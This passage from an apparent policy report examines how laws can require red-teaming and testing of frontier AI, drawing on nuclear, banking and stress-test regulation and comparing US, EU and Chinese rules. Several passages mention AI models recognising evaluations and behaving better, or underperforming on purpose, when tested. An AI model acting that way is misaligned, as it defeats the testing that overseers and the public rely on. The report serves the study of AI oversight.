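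Management requirements suit red-teaming fairly well. A law can require a developer to appoint competent testers, give them access, record what they find and act on it. These are roughly the parts of red-teaming that have stayed the same since 2022. Such requirements can also be quite specific. For example, "Keep every test record for five years" is a rule about management that leaves the choice of attack open. People who want flexible test methods can therefore still support precise laws.

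The leash can fail when the people responsible aren't paying attention, as one of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the human driver who was there to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Similarly, a company can have a safety plan, a committee and complete records while nobody pays enough attention to the test results.

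### What an out-of-date rule costs

The calculation below uses invented figures to show how the cost of writing a rule, the number of cases and the pace of change affect the choice between a rule and a principle.

Suppose a testing rule costs *F* to write or revise and applies to *n* models a year. When it is new, it fits perfectly. For each year that passes without a revision, its misfit adds *m* to the cost of each model, through wasted tests or missed dangers. If officials revise the rule every *T* years, the misfit per model rises from zero to *mT* and averages *mT*/2. The total cost per year is:

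cost = *F*/*T* + *nmT*/2

Frequent revision raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when:

*T* = √(2*F*/(*nm*))

Let *F* be 2 million dollars, *n* be 10 models and *m* be 0.2 million. The alternative is a principle, which never goes out of date but costs 0.5 million more per model to apply, because lawyers, testers and officials have to work out each time what it requires. The principle therefore costs 5 million a year. The rule costs the following, in millions of dollars a year:

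| Years between revisions | Revising the rule | Misfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 (the cheapest interval) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 7.75 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

If an agency revised the rule about every 17 months, the rule would cost much less than the principle. If revision took five years, the principle would be slightly cheaper. The last row uses 93 months, the average time OSHA took to issue a rule, and there the principle is much cheaper. The rule's wording is the same in every row, so a rule that works well when an agency has the power and staff to revise it could work badly in a statute that legislators will not reopen for years.

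The choice also depends on how quickly a rule goes out of date. If *m* is 1 million instead of 0.2 million, even the best interval, between seven and eight months, costs 6.3 million a year, so the principle is the better choice however often officials revise the rule. A rule that names a benchmark might go out of date this quickly, but a duty to keep test records would do so much more slowly. If *m* were only 10,000 dollars, a rule revised once in twenty years would cost 1.1 million a year, and a statute would be a good place for it. Drafters should therefore make this choice separately for each clause of a law.

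Kaplow's point about frequency also applies here. With two models a year, the principle would cost 1 million and the best possible rule about 1.3 million, but with 50 models the principle would cost 25 million and the best rule 6.3 million. If the rule is revised only every five years, the average cost of misfit reaches 0.5 million per model, which cancels out everything saved by not having to apply a principle. With longer gaps between revisions, the rule costs more than the principle however many models it covers.

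The calculation favours the principle by assuming that people apply it correctly. If vague wording allowed careless testing that did another 0.5 million dollars of harm per model, the principle would cost 10 million dollars a year, and even the rule on OSHA's timetable would be cheaper. The calculation also favours the rule by assuming that misfit grows steadily, which it may not. A test can become useless as soon as a new model learns to recognise it, and the harm from a single missed catastrophe would exceed every other figure in the table.

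### A framework for frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed framework for making this choice in frontier AI. It treats rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and covers where each requirement should sit at three levels: legislation, agency rules and voluntary technical standards. The lower levels normally contain more detail.

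Four questions set the limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- **How well do people understand the risk?** If they understand it poorly, a specific rule may miss the danger or burden companies for nothing.
- **Do they know what conduct would reduce it?** Established best practice and agreement among experts both favour detail.
- **How important is legal certainty?** Companies can usually tell more easily whether they have complied with a rule, although a long list of technical rules can be hard to follow too.
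- **Do the companies want what the law wants?** If so, they need fewer instructions. If not, legislators should either prescribe conduct or make sure somebody watches the companies closely.

Another four help to decide who should supply the detail:

- **Who has the expertise and information?** This includes what a body could learn in future.
- **How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that for each body?** Schuett and colleagues warn that voluntary standards can be slow to change, and the late technical standards for the EU's AI Act have since borne them out.
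- **Do that body's interests match the purpose of the law?** A standards committee full of industry representatives may care too much about keeping costs down. A regulator that takes the blame for accidents may care too little about innovation.
- **Can a higher body supervise a lower one?** A regulator should hesitate to delegate a decision that it cannot check or take back.

Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They conclude that requirements on red-teaming and other model evaluations should be "rather abstract for now". The science was young, best practices did not exist, and elicitation was especially hard to specify. A developer's staff know which techniques work on their own model, but those techniques may not work on another company's model.

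They describe three versions of a testing duty. The most abstract would require "adequate methods" for testing a system. A slightly more specific one would mention evaluations and red-teaming, list the capabilities to test for, involve independent third parties and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to release the system. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing regime, which they advise against.

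Reporting duties, by contrast, could already be "quite specific". Governments knew roughly what information they needed, and many companies already published documents describing their models. Companies also had commercial reasons to withhold information, so a vague duty might not lead them to disclose much. California's trouble with its incident-reporting law after the Hugging Face break-in supports this.

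Of the other practices, they thought law could be fairly specific about reporting ordinary software flaws and labelling AI-generated content. They wanted abstract duties on safety frameworks, safety research, preventing misuse and checking training data. They put security somewhere between the two, because national security experts already knew a great deal that developers could use.

Schuett and colleagues go further than the weak conclusion that statutes should not prescribe test methods, because they would also keep methods out of agency rules and technical standards for the time being. But they do not accept that law can only encourage good behaviour. They make three recommendations:

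1. Legislators should bind developers to broad principles, for example that they must reduce risks to an acceptable level.
2. Regulators and independent third parties should closely supervise how developers comply. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct bad practices, and some might even work permanently in developers' offices. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing it.
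3. Governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise.

They expect the law to become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators learn more, though this is not inevitable. American nuclear regulation started with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. But the US military had developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, which is a good reason to begin with principles.

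### Do its assumptions still hold?

The framework's recommendations depend on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that if some of these assumptions are wrong, more detailed rules might be better. They wrote in 2024, and events since then have affected some of the assumptions differently from others.

| Assumption in 2024 | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change fast. | Yes. OpenAI's own models surprised the company at least twice in July 2026. |
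| Many safety practices are immature. | Yes for test methods. Much less so for access, records and outside review. |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. | Partly. Outsiders have invented important ones but often need the developers' help to use them. |
| Developers' interests do not match the public's. | Yes. Anthropic itself has told legislators that companies lack adequate incentives to manage the risks. |
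| Regulators have limited expertise and information. | Probably. Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies agree to show them. |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. | Plausible, but there is little direct evidence. |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. | Yes for the largest. Smaller companies may find it harder as more models cross the computation thresholds. |

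The assumption that AI companies invent safety practices has weakened most. METR's measure of task length, for example, came from outside the companies. But outsiders lack the companies' user conversations and computing power, which gives legislators a reason to write specific rules on access so that outsiders can use the methods they invent.

The approach depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge testing even if they can't prescribe it. Schuett and colleagues call judging "significantly easier" but give little evidence. METR found a miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's risk report, which offers some support, because a reviewer can catch that kind of mistake without knowing how to design a better survey, let alone a better attack.

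METR, however, is not a regulator, and its staff evaluate frontier models for a living. Models that recognise tests also make a reviewer's job harder. If a regulator can't tell good testing from bad, a duty to test "adequately" leaves the decision with the company, whatever the regulator's legal powers. Governments would then have to hire better staff, or pay outside experts to judge the testing, before the principle could have much effect.

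The framework would probably support somewhat more detail today than it did in 2024. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack, so it is too early for a law to prescribe a definition. They have less reason to disagree about whether outside testers need access or whether a developer should keep records. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 comes close to the middle version of the testing duty, since it names four risks and requires an independent evaluator but does not list the tests. The case for more detail may also grow if the number of models above California's threshold rises as analysts project, because regulators would have many more similar cases to decide, and deciding each one from scratch would become expensive.

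## How do other fields write changing practice into law?

Legislators regulated changing technology long before AI, and lawyers have found several ways to require good practice without writing today's methods into law. A statute can refer to the current state of science, a court can hold that a whole industry has been careless, and a regulator can adopt a technical standard that engineers keep up to date. Some laws also require companies to undergo simulated attacks, much as an AI law might require red-teaming.

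### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972, West German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a new type of nuclear reactor, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the operator took every precaution necessary given "existing scientific knowledge and technology", but the Act did not list the precautions. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of a 1977 decision, the judges of the administrative court in Münster thought the clause breached the separation of powers by letting officials license fast breeders. They thought parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria, and referred the question to Germany's highest court.

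In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause and distinguished three ways a statute can refer to changing technology. The right-hand column below applies them to AI.

| Wording in the statute | What officials must find out | What it might require of AI testers |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners accept | Methods that most testers already use. Few would qualify. |
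| State of the art | What the most advanced methods can do, even if they are not yet generally accepted | The methods of the best developers and outside evaluators |
| State of science and technology | What precautions current science calls for | Whatever the latest research shows to be necessary, even if no company does it yet |

The wordings lower in the table keep a statute closer to research but give officials more work. Officials can identify generally recognised rules by asking what most engineers do, but the court noted that this standard lags behind new technology. To establish the state of the art, they have to weigh the technical evidence themselves. At the strictest level, they must refuse a licence if a precaution that scientists consider necessary is not yet technically possible. The EU's AI Act uses the middle wording, "state of the art", in its testing duty for the most capable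 models.

The judges accepted that vague terms leave a "regulatory deficit", which agencies and courts then have to fill. They still preferred vague terms to rigid safety rules, which they called "regression at the expense of safety", because officials can keep adjusting safety measures more easily than parliament can. But only parliament could decide whether Germany should have nuclear power, and it might have to reconsider if unforeseen dangers appeared. The more harm an accident could do, the smaller the chance of it that officials could accept. According to *Constitution and laws*, a page from the German environment ministry (BMUV), officials may license a plant only if the state of science and technology allows them to rule out harm for practical purposes.

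The Kalkar clause shows that law can do more than encourage responsible behaviour, because it bound operators. Its 1959 wording has not needed an amendment to keep up with reactor design. However, German officials could ask a standing commission of reactor experts and experienced technical inspectors what science required. A regulator without such advisers would have to rely on the company applying for the licence.

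An open clause also lets politics influence how it is applied. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but the state government had turned against it and withheld permission to operate. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### Tugboats without radios

Negligence law can also raise a standard of practice without new legislation. The classic American case began in March 1928, when two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair as they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but a gale rose the next day and each tug lost a barge. According to Petersen's *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the storm warnings and took shelter.

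Most tug companies did not supply their crews with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed normal practice in the trade. *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the appeal court's opinion, still upheld the finding that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts "must in the end say what is required" (quoted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page that collects later citations of the case).

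Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so the trade had no uniform custom. Hand concluded that the companies with radios were right and "the others too slack". A careful minority can therefore raise the legal standard for everyone else. If two AI developers routinely ran a test that would have caught a dangerous fault, a third could not safely rely on the defense that most of the industry skipped it.

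Hand had an easier case than a judge would have after an AI disaster. Radios were cheap, and the four tugs in harbour were good evidence that a radio would have helped. A victim of an AI model would have to show that better red-teaming would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. American courts have also traditionally deferred more to doctors than to tug owners, letting the medical profession largely define proper care, and they might treat red-teaming as similarly expert work. Anthropic's 2024 proposal to judge a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe would leave courts with these problems. Their rulings would also come late, as Hand's did, more than four years after the storm.

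### Borrowing engineers' standards

A regulator that needs technical detail sooner can use a document that someone else has already written. American agencies do this through incorporation by reference, which Bremer (2022) explains in a teaching guide for law professors. An agency names a published document in a rule without reprinting it, and the document becomes binding law. The document is often a technical standard written by an industry group, so an agency with few engineers of its own can draw on the knowledge of many others.

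*References to standards in regulations*, a page from Croatia's standards body, HZN, distinguishes dated references from undated ones. Suppose a building regulation cites the 2015 edition of a standard for fire doors. That edition remains binding until someone amends the regulation, even if engineers publish a better one in 2020. If the regulation cites no date, the 2020 edition applies automatically.

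US federal agencies generally have to use dated references. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the proper language of incorporation?* (2022) requires them to state the date and edition of whatever they incorporate. This helps explain how OSHA could still enforce old private standards four decades after adopting them.

An undated reference would have kept OSHA's rules current, but it would have let private committees change the law. Nobody elects these committees, their members often work for the companies concerned, and the agency would not ask for public comment before a new edition took effect. People may also have to pay to read the law. Strauss, in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law*, gives the example of the colours that OSHA requires on workplace caution signs, which an employer could look up only by buying a standard from the American National Standards Institute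 at whatever price the institute chose.

This objection is strongest when a company can be punished for departing from the standard, and weaker when the standard is only one accepted way to comply. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) discusses several compromises, including putting standards in appendices or guidance and letting agencies accept an equivalent method.

If a law cited an AI testing standard without specifying an edition, it would be only as current as the committee's latest edition, and the AI Act's standards are already late. Many of the people qualified to write such a standard also work for the few developers it would bind. A regulator that reviewed each new edition before adopting it would keep control of the law, though updates would be somewhat slower.

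### Hackers in the bank

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has required the most important financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Professional hackers study how criminals or hostile states would attack a particular bank, then try those attacks on the bank's live systems. Regulators had already used this approach in earlier schemes, notably the Bank of England's CBEST (2014) and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU (2018).

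The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail:

- An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The testing firm must supply five references.
- An outside provider researches who might attack the bank and how. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, of which no more than one may go beyond known threats.
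- The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.
- The bank's defenders do not know that a test is under way.
- Officials take part in every phase. They approve the scope and the attack plan, and can stop the bank from hiring unsuitable testers.
- The bank must write a repair plan that gives the root cause of each fault and identifies who will fix it.

These rules are precise but leave the choice of attack open. The regulation outlines the usual stages of a break-in but does not prescribe software or list the weaknesses to look for. If criminals switch to a new technique, the red team can copy it without waiting for an amendment.

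The Commission also based its 12-week minimum on experience from tests under TIBER-EU, according to the preamble. Without comparable experience, a legislator who set a four-week minimum for testing AI models in 2023 would have been guessing.

Two features deal with problems that AI testers also have. The Commission requires secrecy because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would make the result misleading. Secrecy is less effective with AI models, which can often recognise a test from the task itself. The other feature is the "leg-up". If the hackers get stuck, the few bank employees who know about the test can give them information or access so they can go on to examine the inner defences. AI developers do something similar when they give a red team a model without its safety guardrails.

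The regulation is too new for its amendments to reveal much, and there is little evidence on results. The Bank of England publishes summaries of what CBEST testers find, and basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and badly configured systems keep appearing in them. So the tests find real faults, but banks keep making them. There seems to be no public study of whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks. A simple comparison would be unfair anyway, because regulators select large banks, which are also attractive targets.

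### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests nuclear plants by staging mock armed attacks on them. Congress requires the NRC to run these tests at least once every three years, limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results, and make sure that plants correct serious defects. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, inspectors first study the guards' positions and rehearse possible attacks on a model of the site. They then design scenarios around the plant's likely weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

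A mock adversary force carries out the attack with simulated weapons and explosives. It tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core or spent fuel pool. One group of guards fights back while the normal shift keeps protecting the plant.

The attackers' strength and equipment follow the "design-basis threat", an official description of the enemy that a plant must be able to defeat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC toughened this description by order in 2003, without waiting for the formal rule, which it revised in 2007. The plan of attack changes with every site and needs no new rule.

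Plants usually pass. In 2025 the NRC judged 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and it has recorded at most two ineffective exercises a year since 2018. The details are secret, so the public cannot tell whether the guards are very good or the attacks too easy. A pass also shows only that the guards could beat the official threat, and a real enemy might bring more people or better weapons.

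Results from newer inspections suggest that practice helps. The NRC began cybersecurity inspections in their current form in 2022, and they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects fewer of these findings as plants' cybersecurity programmes mature. But plants can also learn to pass a test without becoming much safer, and the history of mock attacks gives some reason to worry about this.

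In 2003, Congress's auditors reported that earlier exercises at nuclear plants had used mock attackers with no training in terrorist tactics, and that plants had added guards or barriers for the tests. The next year, the nuclear industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants.

The clearest case of cheating occurred at a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee that the Energy Department oversees. In a 2003 exercise there, the guards won all four mock battles, although a computer simulation had predicted they would lose two. The department's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen the scenarios beforehand.

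After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to replace its own exercises with a single one that each plant runs while the NRC watches. The change comes after Congress, in a 2024 act, and the president, in a 2025 executive order, told the agency to become more efficient. Plants may become better at finding their own faults, and the exercises will presumably cost less. But a plant that runs its own test has the motive and the opportunity to make it easy. Flexible law makes it easier for officials to improve a test, but also to relax it.

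### A new recession every year

The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a financial disaster. Each year it invents a severe recession and calculates how much each bank would lose. This is not quite red-teaming, because nobody attacks the bank, but it similarly aims to find the conditions under which the bank would fail. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) applies the testing rules to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. According to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), the 2026 test covered 32 banks and used a scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fell by 39 per cent.

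The law requires the Fed to run the stress tests, and the Fed can choose a new scenario without a change to the law. The results normally help determine how much capital a bank needs, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the government first used the tests in 2009 to restore confidence in the banks during the financial crisis. Ten of the 19 banks tested that year needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

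The Fed could choose its stress-test scenarios, but it did not always test for the right danger. Its main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall, as they do in most recessions. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rates had risen sharply. A better scenario would not have exposed the bank's problems, because it was not yet subject to the tests, but the Fed had been preparing other banks for falling rates.

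Writing a fixed test into law can go much worse. In 1992 Congress prescribed a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies. Their regulator took until 2001 to finish the rule, which set out the test's model in full, and then left the model's parameters unchanged. The assumed fall in house prices was also too mild. In July 2008 the regulator's director described both companies as adequately capitalised, and two months later the government took them over.

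Banks still have good reasons to want more openness. If the Fed's model wrongly predicts large losses, a bank has to hold extra capital and may lend less, and it cannot challenge an equation it has never seen. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, complained of "limited transparency", unreasonable year-to-year changes and the lack of a meaningful appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which the bankers' trade association publishes. Bank groups had sued the Fed in December 2024. In an October 2025 staff memo, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients and to invite comments on the scenarios every year.

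Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the plan. In his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that banks would game the models and that the test could become an "ossified exercise". He had earlier compared full disclosure to handing out a test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

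In February 2026 the Fed put off new capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider the public's comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the requirements at "outdated levels". Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the Fed expects this package to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much affecting their overall level. All the large banks had passed the 2026 test and then paid out record sums to shareholders.

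It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models, but Barr's worry is reasonable, because a bank that knows the equations can look for risky assets they treat as safe. The banks' complaint is also reasonable, because a secret calculation can cost them billions. As a compromise, according to Banking Dive, Barr proposed that the Fed stop using the tests to set binding capital requirements and raise those requirements separately. The Fed could then change the models freely, because a surprising result would no longer automatically cost a bank money.

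An AI regulator would face the same choice if it set a pass mark. Developers would reasonably demand to see a test that could block a product worth billions, and they could then train their models to pass it. If a bad result led to closer investigation instead of an automatic ban, the regulator would have a stronger case for keeping the test private.

### How far AI resembles these fields

Banking and nuclear regulators have handled changing threats in much the same way. The statute creates the duty, an agency sets the procedure, and experts choose the content of each test.

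| Field | Duty in statute | Later rules | What can change with each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests (EU) | DORA, 2022 | Testing procedure, 2025 | Likely attackers and their methods |
| Mock attacks (US) | Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 2005 | Official threat, 2007 | The plan of attack |
| Stress tests (US) | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010, amended in 2018 | Capital rules, 2020 and 2026 | The imagined recession and, less freely, the models |

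AI regulators could copy this division of labour, but they would be missing several things that make it work.

Companies had been paying hackers to break into their systems for decades, so banks can hire experienced testers, and the Commission could demand a manager with five years in the job. The same demand in an AI law would exclude almost everyone, because ChatGPT is only four years old and agents that work for hours are even newer. The Commission lets banks use less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances if they manage the extra risk, but in AI this exception would probably become the norm.

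Testers in the older fields also know roughly which threats to test for, because they can work from real bank robberies, military assaults on buildings and house price crashes. The Commission lets a bank base only one of its chosen scenarios on something other than a known threat. Tests for loss of control of an AI system, or for help with an engineered pandemic, would mostly concern disasters that have never happened.

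These tests also have fairly clear results. The guards either stop the attackers or fail to, and the hackers either reach their target system or do not. A stress test produces a number, although people argue about the model behind it. By contrast, reviewers of attacks on chatbots often disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

A nuclear plant changes little in the three years between mock attacks, but an AI developer may release several new models in one year. An AI law would need to require testing when a model or its use changes, as well as at fixed intervals.

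Finally, the older regulators have inside access. The NRC has long stationed inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, bank supervisors can demand confidential records, and officials must take part in every stage of a DORA test. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly lack such rights. Legislators could grant access by statute fairly quickly, but they cannot legislate experience or agreement about what counts as a successful attack.

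## What do AI laws now say about testing?

Testing requirements range from California's, which let each developer decide how to test its models, to a Chinese national standard that specifies how many questions testers must ask a model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. The table compares the main texts on who must test, when, by what method, and what follows from the results. It lists them roughly from least to most specific about the test itself.

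| Text | Who tests? | When? | By what method? | What follows from the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | No duty to test | No fixed time | NIST was to write guidelines | Developer reports them to the government |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer, under its own framework | Report due by the time of release | Developer chooses | Developer must do what its framework promises |
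| FRONTIER Act (US bill, 2026) | Developer; outsiders check the larger ones | Audit every year | Developer chooses | Government can suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Before release | Developer's own written procedure, which outsiders can repeat | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer | No fixed time | State of the art, including adversarial testing | Developer must reduce the risks |
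| EU Code of Practice | Developer and, usually, outside evaluators | Before release and after important changes | State of the art, with conditions on skill, access, time and elicitation | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Provider or an outside body | Before registration and after important updates | At least 2,000 questions, with set sample sizes | Model must reach fixed pass rates |

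The order reflects only what each text settles about testing. SB 53 is near the top, but it has firm rules about what developers must publish.

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's order gave only a broad definition of red-teaming and left the details to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had 270 days to write guidelines that would help developers, especially those of the most capable models, red-team their systems. Companies training models above the order's compute threshold then had to tell the government how those models had performed in tests based on the guidelines. Until the guidelines existed, they had to report any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, such as hacking, self-replication and help with biological weapons.

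The order did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had done no red-teaming could truthfully have reported that it had no results. A bad result also did not prevent a release, because the order used the Defense Production Act to collect information from industry.

NIST published draft guidelines on preventing AI misuse in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. A few days later, before NIST had finished, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidelines. A president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

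### California and New York

The final version of SB 1047 would have gone well beyond reporting by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would have chosen their own tests, but they would have had to test each covered model before release, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and hire an independent auditor every year.

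SB 53 replaced most of this with a duty to publish. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it takes risk assessments into account before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

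A developer that planned only one afternoon of testing could probably comply by publishing that plan and following it. But customers, journalists and investors could then read the plan, and the developer could not claim to be doing more.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to what is essentially Collingridge's dilemma. California lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Officials can check the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better laws later. California still has to settle questions such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

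New York's amended RAISE Act takes nearly the same approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither New York nor California requires an outside evaluation, although legislators in both states drafted such a requirement. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, California's legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's first version also included it, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept it.

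Industry opposition is a likelier explanation for these removals than the speed of research. The duty didn't specify a test method that could go out of date, and two legislatures had managed to draft it.

### The EU's Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, of which red-teaming is the best-known kind, and developers must document the testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. CSIS describes all these duties as broadly worded and says legislators chose a flexible arrangement because generative AI was so new.

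It is hard for a testing protocol to be both "standardised" and "state of the art". A protocol usually becomes standard after many testers have used it for some time, and by then the best testers may be using newer ones. Testers have hardly any standard protocols for agents that work for hours.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives developers much more detail. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

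### What the Code requires of testers

A developer that signs the Code makes the following commitments about its most thorough tests:

- The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. A relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would normally count, and in a "nascent" field so would equivalent experience.
- The team must have "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version "with the fewest safety mitigations".
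- The team must have time to design, run and analyse its tests. For most risks and methods, "at least 20 business days" is appropriate.
- Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Testers must match what the relevant wrongdoers could get out of the model, and must give it tools like those it will have in ordinary use.
- Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, with adequate access, information and time of their own.

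Experienced testers are scarce, so the Code sensibly accepts people who have learned the same skills in a related field. The EU's rules on hacking tests for banks don't allow this.

The Code also gives the 20 business days only as an example, whereas the imaginary 2023 rule set a fixed minimum of four weeks. Under the Code, a developer whose agent needs ten weeks of testing already has to allow ten weeks.

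The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. A company therefore can't defend a poor test by pointing out that its competitors run the same one. Judge Hand reached a similar result in the tugboat case, but he ruled after the barges had sunk.

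The Code's wording deals well with models that recognise tests, although its drafters finished in July 2025, before much of the research on the problem. Its definition of deception covers a model that notices an evaluation and underperforms. For models that behave better when they recognise a test, the Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that the results must be a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Testers can demonstrate this by, for example, recording how the test environment differs from the real world. The Code does not tell them how to remove the difference, and researchers do not yet know how to do so reliably.

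The Code mentions red-teaming only in a list of possible methods, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. But it requires some "open-ended testing" to look for unexpected behaviour, so a company could not comply by running just a fixed set of questions.

### Who decides whether a model passes?

Under the Code, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market, and again after certain important changes. In between, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. The timing of these tests matters because OpenAI's models caused trouble in July 2026, before their release. A developer that chose its points badly could miss such behaviour while following its own schedule.

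The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable levels of model ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case the model can do more than the tests showed. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale.

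The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, then receives a report with the developer's reasons and all the relevant results. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers asked and what the model did, and the Office can ask for more. This lets officials look at the evidence without designing the test themselves. They could spot a plainly silly test from five samples, but they would need far more to find a fault that appears once in a thousand runs.

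The developer can skip the outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. Among other things, the model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks. Minor updates might qualify, but a new frontier model usually would not. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Competent evaluators are scarce, so this exception could be important.

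CSIS reports that even this reduced requirement caused a heated debate. Companies complained that it went beyond the Act, which permits internal evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies were right about the text of the Act, so a developer that rejects the Code could argue that its own staff's tests are enough.

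The Code requires developers to give independent researchers further access, free of charge, after a model is released. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements are as precise as any in the Code, and advances in testing are unlikely to make them obsolete.

### Keeping the Code up to date

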